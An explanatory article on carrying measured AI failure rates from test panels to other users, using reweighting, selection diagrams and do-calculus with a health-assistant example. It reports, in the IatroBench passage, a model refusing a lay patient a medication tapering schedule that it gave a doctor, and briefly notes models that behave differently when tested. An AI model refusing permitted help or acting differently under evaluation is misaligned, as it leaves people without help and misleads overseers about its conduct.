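# Carrying measured AI failure rates from one population of users and tasks to another

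## What does an AI failure rate measure, and of whom?

A failure rate is the share of an AI system's interactions in which the output counts as a failure under a stated scoring rule, whether or not it harms anyone. Developers publish such rates for factual errors, unsafe answers and many other faults, usually in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model.

Every published AI failure rate comes from testing a system on particular tasks, set by particular people or by prompts standing in for them. Buyers and regulators usually care about other people and other tasks. Medicine has long had the same problem, because the patients who enrol in a drug trial often differ from those who later take the drug. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) gives the example of cancer trials, which include few African Americans although they face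 a higher risk of many cancers. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a formal theory of the problem. It criticizes earlier work for mostly listing "threats", the reasons a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely stating the assumptions under which the result would hold.

### What the rate depends on

A failure rate depends on the model version, the product around the model, the users, the tasks and the scoring rule. It can be written as a conditional probability, P(failure | model, product, users, tasks, rule), where the bar means "given". For instance, P(failure | lay user) is the share of lay users' conversations that fail. The model version is the trained network as of a particular date. The product includes the standing instructions, the search tool and any software that stores notes and passes messages between steps, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. The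 scoring rule defines what counts as a failure, who or what judges it, and whether the rate is per claim, per answer or per conversation.

In an invented example, an assistant that gives health advice fails in 1% of its conversations with medical specialists and 6% of those with lay users. The company tests it on a panel in which specialists hold 80% of the conversations, so the failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%. It then opens the assistant to the public, where specialists hold 30% of the conversations, and the rate becomes 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%. The rate rises because the mix of users has changed, even though the model and the risk to each kind of user are the same.

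The weights in this sum are shares of conversations, which can differ from shares of people. If specialists made up 30% of the public but talked to the assistant three times as often as lay users, they would account for about 56% of the conversations, and the failure rate would be 3.2%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many incidents a deployment will produce by multiplying the failure probability by the number of responses. Using the panel's 2.0%, the company would expect 20,000 failures in a million conversations, but the public would encounter 45,000. Even with the right rate, the result is a first approximation, because the multiplication assumes independent responses and fixed operating conditions.

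### Same model, different number

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured a gap between lay users and specialists with 22 clinical cases, each written both as a patient's question and as a doctor's request for advice. In one case, the patient takes alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly. Their psychiatrist has retired, and they have ten days of pills left. Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave the doctor one in all five. In the pairs that Gringras audited, models scored 13.1 percentage points lower for lay people on critical actions that conflict with safety training, such as supplying that schedule. Scores on other actions did not differ significantly. Credentials are only part of the explanation, because the two versions also differ in tone, wording and clinical detail. Gringras also picked cases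 in which caution and medical need conflict, so the 13.1-point gap describes only those cases.

The choice of tasks can matter as much. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.2 model on conversations built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a test is useful for tracking progress between versions, but ordinary users can learn little from it about how often the model will fail. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 runs of six models across four safety benchmarks and found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes.

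The scaffold explained only 0.5% in the same experiment, but its effect was large in some cases. One of the three scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and then combines their answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The other two scaffolds scored within two points of the bare model on average.

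Capability scores can vary more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with a harness that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

*ShellBench* (2026), by contrast, attributes 75.5% of the variation in safety failures to the model and 4.7% to the harness, across eleven models in 55 combinations of model and harness. A harness may well have little effect on a model's safety rate if it gives the model the whole task, but it may have a larger effect if it changes what the model sees. An evaluator has no way to know which kind a product uses without examining its harness.

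Settings within a single product matter too. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, to capture the vast majority of usage, and capability at the highest. A month later, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quoted a disclaimer on the company's blog that scores "are the maximum at any effort". A reader who compares a capability score with a safety rate may therefore be comparing two different configurations.

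The scoring rule can also change the failure rate, even when the model's answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. A single judge model then graded every answer under twelve differently worded instructions that shared one definition of harm. Depending on the wording, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison and so could not say which wording was most accurate.

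A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI found that 12.7% of its o3 model's factual claims on ChatGPT traffic were wrong, and that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so GPT-4o did slightly worse than o3 per claim but better per response.

A failure rate needs a separate rule for counting questions the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, on a test of factual questions, one OpenAI model declined to answer 52% of the time and another 1%. Scoreboards that rank by accuracy alone favour the model that guesses, but OpenAI argues that a wrong answer is worse than none.

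Using another model to judge the health-advice assistant's conversations would save money but could give unreliable results. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges separated complete from incomplete medical answers, as marked by clinicians, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1% and 6% in the example would mean little if they came from such a judge.

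### Source and target populations

The source population is the users, tasks and conditions for which an evaluator measured a rate, and the target population is those for which somebody wants a rate. In the example, the panel is the source and the public is the target.

Degtiar and Rose distinguish generalizing a result from transporting it. Generalizing means extending a result to a larger population that includes the source, as when the company scores 1,000 of its own users' conversations and draws a conclusion about all of them. Transporting means applying the result to a population that lies at least partly outside the source, as when the company applies the panel's rate to the public. If the company draws its 1,000 conversations at random, random sampling justifies the conclusion, apart from chance error. A panel of hospital staff is not a random sample of the patients at home, so transporting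 its rate to them requires assumptions about what the two populations have in common.

It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of interaction found in the target occurs in the source. If the panel had consisted only of specialists, its measured failure rate would have been 1%, and no calculation on its data could have produced the 6%.

A result has internal validity if it is unbiased for the population the researchers sampled, and external validity if it also holds in another setting. The panel's 2.0% may be internally valid and still be wrong by more than half for the public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats to both kinds of validity in experiments that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. Internal validity suffers when the developer updates the model during the study, or when people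 in the control group quietly use an AI system anyway. External validity suffers when the later users have less experience with AI or the later model is a different one. The paper advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) extends the question of external validity to time periods and workflows.

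Most statistical methods for applying a result to a new population deal with differences between people. These methods assume, as Degtiar and Rose point out, that the setting, the treatment and the measurement of outcomes stay the same. Reweighting the panel from 80% specialists to 30% corrects for the change in users. If the public version also has a new search tool, or a stricter judge scores it, the 4.5% is wrong because reweighting doesn't correct for those changes.

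Expertise makes the reweighting necessary in the example. It is an effect modifier, meaning a trait of the user, task or setting with which the failure rate, or the effect of changing the system, varies. The 1% and 6% are the failure rates for groups with different expertise. A trait changes the overall rate between source and target only if failures vary with it and its distribution differs between the two. Left-handed people may be more common in one population than the other, but an evaluator can ignore handedness if left-handed people meet failures as often as everyone else.

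A developer comparing two versions may need only the change in failure rate, which can be the same in two populations whose rates differ. Suppose an update cuts the rate by half a percentage point in both groups, to 0.5% for specialists and 5.5% for lay users. The panel's rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5% and the public's from 4.5% to 4.0%. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, carrying over a risk difference requires adjusting only for traits that differ between the populations and alter that difference, whereas carrying over the rate itself requires adjusting for every trait that differs between them and predicts the outcome. A company that only wants to know how much its update helps can therefore manage with less information about the public.

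The same relative improvement can be a different absolute improvement in each population. An update that halved every group's failure rate would lower the overall rate by one percentage point on the panel and by 2.25 points among the public. The same thing happens in the blood-pressure trials that Colnet and colleagues use as their illustration. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild risk and in patients at moderate risk, but lowered it by 0.6 percentage points in the mild group and by 8 points in the moderate group.

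### The rate if everyone used the model

When data come from ordinary use, people choose their tools, so a conditional failure rate depends partly on who chose the tool. Suppose 1,000 members of the public, 300 of them specialists, each hold one conversation with one of two health assistants. The familiar one, m, attracts 240 of the specialists and 60 of the lay people. On average, its logs will contain 2.4 failures among the specialists and 3.6 among the lay users, or 6 in 300 conversations. So P(failure | m), the rate among people who happen to use m, is 2.0%.

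A health service that plans to give m to all 1,000 users needs a different quantity, the failure rate if everyone in the population used model m, which Pearl writes as P(failure | do(m)). Pearl and Bareinboim say the do-expression describes a treatment "administered uniformly to the population". The 300 specialists would encounter 3 failures and the 700 lay users 42, so P(failure | do(m)) is 4.5%. The log's 2.0% correctly records what happened, but the health service would be wrong to use it as a forecast.

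In a benchmark the evaluator sends every prompt to the model, so nobody's choice of tool distorts the result, and the test gives P(failure | do(m)) for its own population directly. Carrying that rate to the public then takes the sum from the start of the example, with the group-specific rates from the source and the group shares from the target:

P(failure | do(m)) in the target = 1% × 0.3 + 6% × 0.7 = 4.5%

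The sum is correct only if lay users in the public encounter failures as often as lay users on the panel did. To decide when such an assumption is reasonable, Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark where two populations may differ.

### A target without limits

Aviation law narrows the target population in advance. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits a large airplane to certain kinds of operation, based on its certification category and installed equipment. A general-purpose assistant has no such limits, and its target population is open.

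The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model by its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that evaluators of a task-specific system can define the inputs it will receive and test it on those inputs, while evaluators of a general-purpose system resort to testing broad properties such as reasoning or bias. One remedy is to specify the conditions in which a general model should operate, as makers of self-driving cars do for their vehicles. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes this, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

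A failure rate for all of a general assistant's traffic can hide a high failure rate in a particular use. Health conversations made up roughly 0.55% of the two million public chats that *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites. If the assistant failed in 4.5% of them, those failures would add about 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate.

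## How can a causal diagram show whether a rate will hold for other users?

The arithmetic behind the 4.5% forecast for the health assistant is no evidence that the panel's failure rate for each group also holds among the public. A causal diagram helps because whoever draws it has to mark every place where the two populations may differ, and so has to decide whether failure itself is one of them. Pearl and Bareinboim devised the marks and worked out which arrangements of them allow a result from one population to be applied to another.

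### Arrows and blocked paths

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the health example, expertise has an arrow to failure and another to the choice of assistant, because specialists favour the familiar one. The choice of assistant also has an arrow to failure. A dashed arc between two variables represents an unmeasured factor that affects both. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including none. For example, an evaluator who draws no arrow from handedness to failure claims that handedness has no direct effect on failure.

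An equation sets each variable's value as a function of the variables that point to it and of background factors outside the diagram. Nobody needs to know what the function is. The do-operator replaces one of these equations. Under do(m), everyone uses assistant m, regardless of what would normally decide their choice. On the diagram, the arrows into the choice of assistant disappear and the rest stays the same.

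Two variables can be correlated only if a path connects them, and a path may follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the value of a variable along the path can block it. Suppose expertise affects failure only through the wording of the prompt, so the path is expertise → prompt → failure. An evaluator who knows the prompt then learns nothing more about the risk of failure from the user's expertise. Knowing a common cause also blocks a path, as in writing style ← expertise → failure. People who write in plain words may encounter more failures because many of them are lay people, but among users of equal expertise, writing style does not predict failure.

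The rule reverses where two arrows point into the same variable. Suppose that a company sends a conversation to a review queue if the user is a lay person or the question concerns a medicine, and that these two facts are unrelated in the traffic as a whole. They become related inside the queue, because any specialist's conversation there must concern a medicine. The path between them stays closed unless someone looks only at conversations in the queue, or selects conversations by something the queue affects.

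Two variables in a causal diagram are "d-separated" when a set of known variables blocks every path between them. They are then statistically independent, given the known variables, in any data generated as the diagram describes.

### Marking where two populations differ

To build a selection diagram, an evaluator starts with a causal diagram that holds in both populations and adds a square node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism or background conditions might differ between them. On the health panel, S points at expertise and stands for whatever gave the panel a higher share of specialists than the public. The arrows from S only mark where the populations may differ and, unlike the other arrows, do not represent causal effects (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025, *Transporting*).

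With an asterisk for the target population, moving from source to target amounts to setting S to its target value, s*:

P*(failure | do(m)) = P(failure | do(m), s*)

If a set of measured variables blocks every path from S to failure in the diagram, the failure rate within each group defined by those variables is the same in both populations.

Carrying a rate from one population to another relies on the assumption that no S node points at the outcome. In the health example, leaving failure unmarked means assuming that the rates of 1% for specialists and 6% for lay users also apply to the public. An evaluator who has no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism must put an S node at every variable, and then the source data provide no information about the target. An S node that points only at the choice of treatment doesn't prevent transport, because the experimenter assigns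 the treatment. It therefore doesn't matter that the public would pick an assistant for different reasons than the panel would.

Several things can put an S node at failure or just before it. A stricter judge changes which responses count as failures, and a model that behaves differently when tested changes how prompts lead to responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a subtler case where the prompts stay the same but a new version of the system writes in a different style. If the judge model is biased towards some styles, the same score no longer corresponds to the same true quality. The paper proposes checking, for each new version, whether the judge's calibrated scores match trusted labels on average, and recalibrating or declining to report a rate if they don't.

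Degtiar and Rose state the condition for carrying a result to another population without using diagrams. Among people with the same measured traits, the outcome a person would have under each treatment must be independent of which population the person belongs to. A causal diagram provides a way to work out which traits would satisfy this condition.

Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability using observations from the source, experiments in the source, and observations from the target. An effect is transportable if every model that fits both these data and the selection diagram gives the same value for it. For an AI developer, the three kinds of data might be past usage logs, benchmark runs, and a survey of the people who will use the product.

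### Three examples and their formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with the example of applying the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York City. X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and Z is a third variable whose distribution differs between the cities.

In the first example, Z is age. New Yorkers are older on average, so S points at age and at nothing else. Age blocks the path from S to the outcome, and the age-specific effects measured in Los Angeles hold in New York. The formula weights them by New York's ages, with Σ_z meaning "add up over every value of z":

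P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Expertise corresponds to age in the health example, and the formula gives the 4.5% already calculated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies similar weights to harmful requests. For a model with a refusal rate of 0.9 for both sexual content and violent extremism, weighting by how common each kind of request is gives estimated frequencies of real exposure that differ by an order of magnitude. The weighting assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which again means that the diagram has no S node at the outcome.

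In the second example, neither study recorded age, and Z is language proficiency, which goes with age but has no effect on treatment or outcome. The right formula now depends on why the two cities differ in proficiency. New Yorkers may have the same ages as Angelenos and simply acquire the skill younger. In that case S points at proficiency, where its arrow meets the arrow from age, so the path to the outcome stays closed as long as nobody adjusts for proficiency. The Los Angeles result then holds in New York as it stands:

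P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

If the proficiency gap instead reflects a real difference in age, the unadjusted result is wrong.

In AI evaluation, writing style can be a proxy for expertise in the same way. Suppose the panel's records show style but not expertise. On the panel, 90% of specialists and 10% of lay users write in technical terms, and the failure rate is 1.14% in technical conversations and 4.46% in plain ones. The developer wants rates for two new populations, a second hospital and the general public. In both, 34% of conversations are technical. At the hospital, specialists hold 80% of the conversations, as on the panel, but only 40% of specialists write in technical terms, because they dictate on their phones. Among the general public, 30% are specialists, and specialists and lay users write as they do on the panel.

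Reweighting by style gives 3.3% for both populations, but the true rate is 2.0% in the hospital and 4.5% among the public. The panel's rate needed no adjustment for the hospital, and reweighting by style corrects only part of the error for the public. In the hospital, 73% of the people who write plainly are specialists, against 31% on the panel, so the panel's rate for plain writers describes a different group of people. The developer can't tell which situation they are in from data on style, however much they collect, without knowing how the difference in style came about. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gives a similar pair of diagrams, which are statistically indistinguishable even though the effect is transportable in only one of them.

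In the third example, Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who find that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell cholesterol-lowering products, so cholesterol no longer responds to the original drug as it did in the trial. S points at the marker, and the formula becomes:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

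Each marker level is now weighted by how common it is among people in the target population who take the treatment. Reweighting by P*(z) would be wrong, because the treatment affects the marker.

Follow-up prompts resemble the marker because users write them after seeing how the system behaves. Suppose a new version of the assistant asks each user for a list of their medicines. On the panel, 70% of users supply the full list. Conversations fail 1% of the time with the list and 8% without it, so the panel's overall failure rate is 3.1%. In a small public pilot, only 40% of users supply the list, and the formula gives 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%. If a developer instead took the weights from the public's conversations with all assistants, perhaps 20% of which contain such a list, the formula would give 6.6%.

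The 5.2% depends on conversations without a list failing as often among the public as on the panel. It also depends on there being no hidden trait, such as being well organized, that leads people both to join the pilot and to supply the list. If the developer doubts the second condition, it can assign the assistant at random to some members of the public and record only whether they supply the list. Pearl and Bareinboim note that such an experiment allows transport under weaker assumptions. The example covers one round of reaction. When users change their habits over months, the diagram needs separate nodes for each period, because it cannot contain loops.

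### One diagram for a failure rate

A fuller diagram for the health assistant has six variables: the user's expertise, the task, the prompt, the model, the response and failure. Expertise points to the task, because patients and doctors want help with different things, and to the prompt, because they word the same request differently. The task also points to the prompt. The prompt and the model point to the response. The response and the task point to failure, because the same text can be right for one task and wrong for another. Nothing points to the model, because the evaluator assigns it.

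Suppose the public differs from the panel in who the users are and in what they ask about. S nodes then point to expertise and to the task. Each variable without one is a claim that the developer has to defend:

- No S at the prompt means that a lay person with a question about a medicine words it at home as they would on the panel.
- No S at the response means that the public gets the same version of the model in the same product.
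- No S at failure means that the same scoring rule applies.

Writing f for failure, e for expertise and t for the task, the derivation starts from the definition of the target rate and splits it by expertise and task:

P*(f | do(m)) = P(f | do(m), s*) = Σ_e,t P(f | do(m), e, t, s*) × P(e, t | do(m), s*)

Conditioning on both expertise and task blocks every path from the S nodes to failure, so s* drops out of the first factor. Task alone would not be enough, because S and expertise both have arrows into it. Conditioning on task therefore opens a path from S to expertise, and from there through the prompt to failure. Conditioning on expertise as well blocks that path.

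The second factor simplifies because the model has no arrow to expertise or task. Giving people a particular assistant changes neither who they are nor, in this diagram, what they came to ask, so do(m) drops out. The remaining term, P(e, t | s*), is the mix of users and tasks in the target:

P*(f | do(m)) = Σ_e,t P(f | do(m), e, t) × P*(e, t)

With invented rates for two tasks, the calculation looks like this:

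| Conversation | Failure rate on the panel | Share of panel | Share of public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, symptoms | 0.5% | 40% | 15% |
| Specialist, medicines | 1.5% | 40% | 15% |
| Lay user, symptoms | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Lay user, medicines | 12% | 5% | 35% |

The panel's rates are still 2.0% overall, 1% for specialists and 6% for lay users, but the public's rate is now 5.9%. Adjusting for expertise alone would give 4.5%, because it doesn't account for lay people at home asking about medicines more often than lay people on the panel.

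A developer with a sample of the public's actual prompts would not need data on users' expertise. In this diagram, conditioning on the task and the prompt also blocks every path from S to failure, so the developer could just run the sampled prompts through the model and score the answers for the task. This works even if S has an arrow to the prompt. It doesn't work if scoring depends on whether the reader understood the answer, because expertise then has its own arrow to failure. In a long conversation, it works only for the opening prompt, because later prompts depend on the model's earlier answers.

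Adding variables can make the two groups harder to balance. Webster-Clark and colleagues carried results from a breast cancer trial with 3,871 patients to 46,739 patients in a national registry, and included every variable that predicted the outcome and appeared in both sources. Age and one tumour marker differed so much between the two groups that weighting could not balance some of the other variables. They note that blocking every path from S is sufficient but can mean including variables that do no harm. A diagram alone cannot show which variables alter the size of an effect.

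### When a formula exists

In the formula for the target rate, the group-specific failure rates contain do(m) but no S, so the developer can estimate them on the panel. The mix of users and tasks contains S but no do(m), so the developer can find it by observing the public. More generally, by Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 1, an effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can rewrite P(y | do(x), s) so that S appears only in terms without a do-operator.

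Do-calculus has three rules, each of which applies only when certain paths in the diagram are blocked. The first drops an observation, the second replaces an action with an observation, and the third drops an action. The derivation above used the first rule to remove s* and the third to remove do(m).

A failed attempt to find a formula might only mean that nobody tried the right sequence of steps. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that the three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive a formula whenever one exists. They also gave an algorithm that either returns the formula or identifies the part of the diagram that prevents it. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, add that when the algorithm fails, transport is impossible from the diagram and data alone,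 however large the sample. Extra assumptions, such as that two causes do not interact, can still make it possible.

A formula also shows which variables nobody needs to measure. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the formula omits two of the seven variables. Their 2011 paper applies the same reasoning to plain statistical relationships. It describes a classifier that an analyst can adapt to a new setting by re-estimating one relationship between two background variables, without collecting new labels.

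### A diagram with no formula

The smallest diagram that makes transport impossible has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden common cause of both, and an S node at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no transport formula exists for it by constructing two models that produce the same available data but give different answers. Their models can be retold as a story about two assistants, A and B.

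Suppose that half of all users have a complicated case and nobody records which half. In the source population, assistant A fails everyone with a simple case and assistant B fails everyone with a complicated one. People know what suits them, so those with complicated cases choose A, the others choose B, and the logs contain no failures. When researchers assign the assistants at random, each fails half of its users. People in the target population choose the same way, but every logged conversation there fails.

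The developer wants to know how often A would fail if everyone in the target used it. The pattern may have reversed, so that A now fails the complicated cases and B the simple ones, in which case A's rate would be 50%. A's rate would instead be 100% if both assistants now fail everybody. These two possibilities would produce the same source logs, source experiment results and target logs, so the developer cannot tell them apart by any calculation on these data.

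Without the hidden cause, the developer could find A's failure rate in a target population that already uses the assistants by scoring its logs, even with an S node at failure. This would need no data from the source. Before launch there are no such logs, and the S node prevents the developer from transporting the source's rate. With the hidden cause, the developer needs an experiment in the target or a record of how complicated each case is. The record would help only if some people with equally complicated cases chose different assistants.

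Studies of different populations can sometimes be combined to estimate an effect in a target population when no single study is enough. *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) considers a drug that affects survival only through a biomarker. In one study population, the drug changes the marker as it does in the target. In another, survival depends on the marker as it does in the target. Neither study alone gives the drug's effect in the target, but a formula can combine the marker's response from the first with the survival rates from the second. Researchers also cannot always run the experiment they want. For example, they cannot assign people a cholesterol level. *Causal Transportability with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) shows that a randomized trial of diet can reveal the effect of cholesterol on heart disease in another population, provided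 that diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and a few further conditions hold. Both papers give necessary and sufficient conditions for such calculations.

### Who could justify the diagram?

A developer of a general-purpose assistant may reply that nobody could draw the assistant's selection diagram with any confidence. Mukundan and colleagues make a related objection to performance claims about open-ended use. They argue that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not show that future inputs will follow it. Past conversations cannot establish what will produce the next ones, because inputs may depend on users' choices, the model's responses, the interface and the workflow. They conclude that a benchmark average does not guarantee future performance without justified assumptions connecting the test to future use.

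A selection diagram requires even more than a distribution of inputs. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) sets out the standard conditions. The two populations must have the same variables and the same arrows, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. A patient asking about pills and a programmer fixing a bug have few variables in common beyond a prompt and a response.

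Pearl and Bareinboim answer that anyone who applies a result elsewhere already makes such assumptions. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites critics to look for ways it could fail. The threats listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are real, but a hospital that has to choose an assistant this year will still apply some result from elsewhere, on assumptions it may never write down.

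*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example of an unexamined assumption. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on retrieved documents, assuming that an answer based on real documents could not contain invented material. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. To show their assumption in a causal diagram, the vendors would have had to leave out an arrow, and a critic could then have questioned the omission.

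Reynolds also notes that transportability theory gives stronger formal results than other approaches, but for a narrower kind of inference. The theory cannot establish that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing a selection diagram requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, and that an analyst must know, at least roughly, where the populations differ.

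Their reply is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it does not supply the missing knowledge. An accurate diagram of all of a general assistant's traffic would have an S node at nearly every variable, so under the theory its benchmark rate could not be carried over. The method is more promising for a single use with a known group of users. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible model of its inputs, and they credit Pearl and Bareinboim's framework with making the assumptions explicit. The health assistant's developer could check one assumption, that no S node is needed at the prompt, by comparing how lay panel members and patients at home word the same question about a medicine.

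## Has the mix of users changed, or the failure rate within each group?

The developer of the health assistant forecast a public failure rate of 4.5% from the panel's failure rate for each group and each group's share of public conversations. Suppose that after launch the developer scores a random sample of public conversations and finds a failure rate of 6.6%. Specialists still hold 30% of the conversations, and 1% of theirs still fail, but 9% of lay users' conversations fail instead of 6%, so the overall rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 9% = 6.6%.

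The public's rate is therefore 4.6 percentage points above the panel's 2.0%. The change in the mix of users accounts for 2.5 of those points, and the higher failure rate among lay users accounts for the other 2.1 (0.7 × 3 points).

Covariate shift is a change in how common each group is while the failure rate within each group stays the same. Reweighting corrects for it completely, but it doesn't correct for a change in the failure rates or for a group missing from the panel, such as parents asking about infants.

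Covariate shift is easy to confuse with effect modification. Covariate shift is a difference in makeup between two populations, such as a panel with 80% specialists and a public with 30%. Effect modification is a difference in failure rate between groups, which can exist within one population. For example, expertise is an effect modifier if the assistant's failure rate differs between specialists and non-specialists on the panel.

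### Dividing the gap

The split into 2.5 and 2.1 points depends on the order of the calculation, which first changes the mix at the old rates and then changes the rates within the new mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same order to divide a drop in a model's performance. In the opposite order, the higher failure rate among lay users would add only 0.6 points, because they account for only 20% of the panel's conversations, and the change in mix would add 4.0. The two answers differ by 1.5 points because lay users became both more common and more likely to meet a failure. Neither order is wrong, but a developer who quotes one split without naming the order can mislead readers about how much each cause contributed.

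Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two mixes by comparing the rates on a third mix, made up of what both populations have in common. If p is a group's share of the source and q its share of the target, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is large only if both shares are. For the health assistant, the shared mix is 58% specialists and 42% lay users. The gap then has three parts:

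- 1.1 points from moving from the panel's mix to the shared mix, at the panel's rates
- 1.2 points from replacing the panel's rates with the public's, within the shared mix
- 2.3 points from moving from the shared mix to the public's mix, at the public's rates

Cai and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each part. If the first is large, the target has more of the hard cases that the source already contained, so reweighting the existing data may be enough. If the second is large, the remedy is to collect new scored data from the target or to find an additional trait that explains the difference. If the third is large, the target has cases that were rare or absent in the source, and somebody has to collect them. Their example is a model that predicts employment from demographic data, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They also warn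 that the division between the two mix terms, the first and third parts, can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

Their advice to look for an additional trait matters for the health assistant, because a change in a group's failure rate may come from a change in the mix within that group. In the earlier example with two tasks, lay users asked about medicines more often at home than on the panel, which alone would raise their failure rate from 6% to 8%. Of the 2.1 points that seemed to come from a changed failure rate, 1.4 would then come from the mix of tasks, and 0.7 would need another explanation. Whether a gap counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which traits the evaluator has recorded.

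### Data that tell the cases apart

A developer can measure the public's mix without scoring any answers, for example by asking new users whether they work in medicine. To measure the failure rate within each group, it needs scored conversations from the public. With 400 scored lay conversations, a measured rate of 9% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, just enough to rule out the panel's 6%. With 100, the margin is 5.6 points, so the difference from 6% could be due to chance.

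Degtiar and Rose sort the checks in a similar way, into those that compare the characteristics of people in the two populations and those that compare outcomes among people who received the same treatment. They add that most checks of characteristics take little account of which traits are effect modifiers. A developer who compared only demographics might worry about a harmless difference in handedness, and could not detect that the failure rate among lay users had risen from 6% to 9%.

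Checking overlap by hand is simple when there are two groups, but hard when each conversation has dozens of traits. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which population an example came from. Examples it cannot place confidently are the kind found in both. If the classifier could confidently identify most of the public's conversations, the panel would contain few like them.

Overlap can also be too small to give a reliable failure rate. A panel with ten lay conversations includes lay users, but if their true failure rate is 6%, there is a 54% chance that none of the ten fails. In that case, the developer would multiply a measured rate of zero by the 70% of the public who are lay users.

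Recording more traits makes it more plausible that the failure rate within each group is the same in both populations, but it leaves fewer conversations in each group. Some traits separate the populations entirely. Degtiar and Rose give the example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where nobody can adjust for the type of hospital because no site in the study is a clinic. If every panel member used the assistant at work and every member of the public uses it at home, the developer has to either assume that location doesn't affect the failure rate once expertise and task are known, or run a test in people's homes.

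When the tests leave out some groups, the developer can narrow the claim. Colnet and colleagues note that researchers can restrict the target to the people the source covers. The result then describes what would happen if the study's entry criteria also applied to the target population. If the tests left out conversations about infants, and these made up a tenth of the public's conversations, the developer could publish a rate for the other nine tenths. To cover the whole public, the developer would need new tests or, failing those, bounds on the rate.

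A stable average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose lay users' failure rate falls from 4% to 2% for questions about symptoms and rises from 12% to 14% for questions about medicines. If they ask equal numbers of each, their overall rate stays at 8%, but people asking about medicines are worse off. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method called SHIFT that looks for such subgroups. An expert must first decide how large a subgroup, and how large a change within it, would matter in practice.

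### One safeguard, four forecasts

A developer may want to carry over the effect of a change to the system rather than a failure rate, and then has to choose how to express that effect. Suppose a safeguard cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5% in a test. The developer wants to know what it will do in two target populations where the baselines, the failure rates without the safeguard, are 40% and 2% of conversations.

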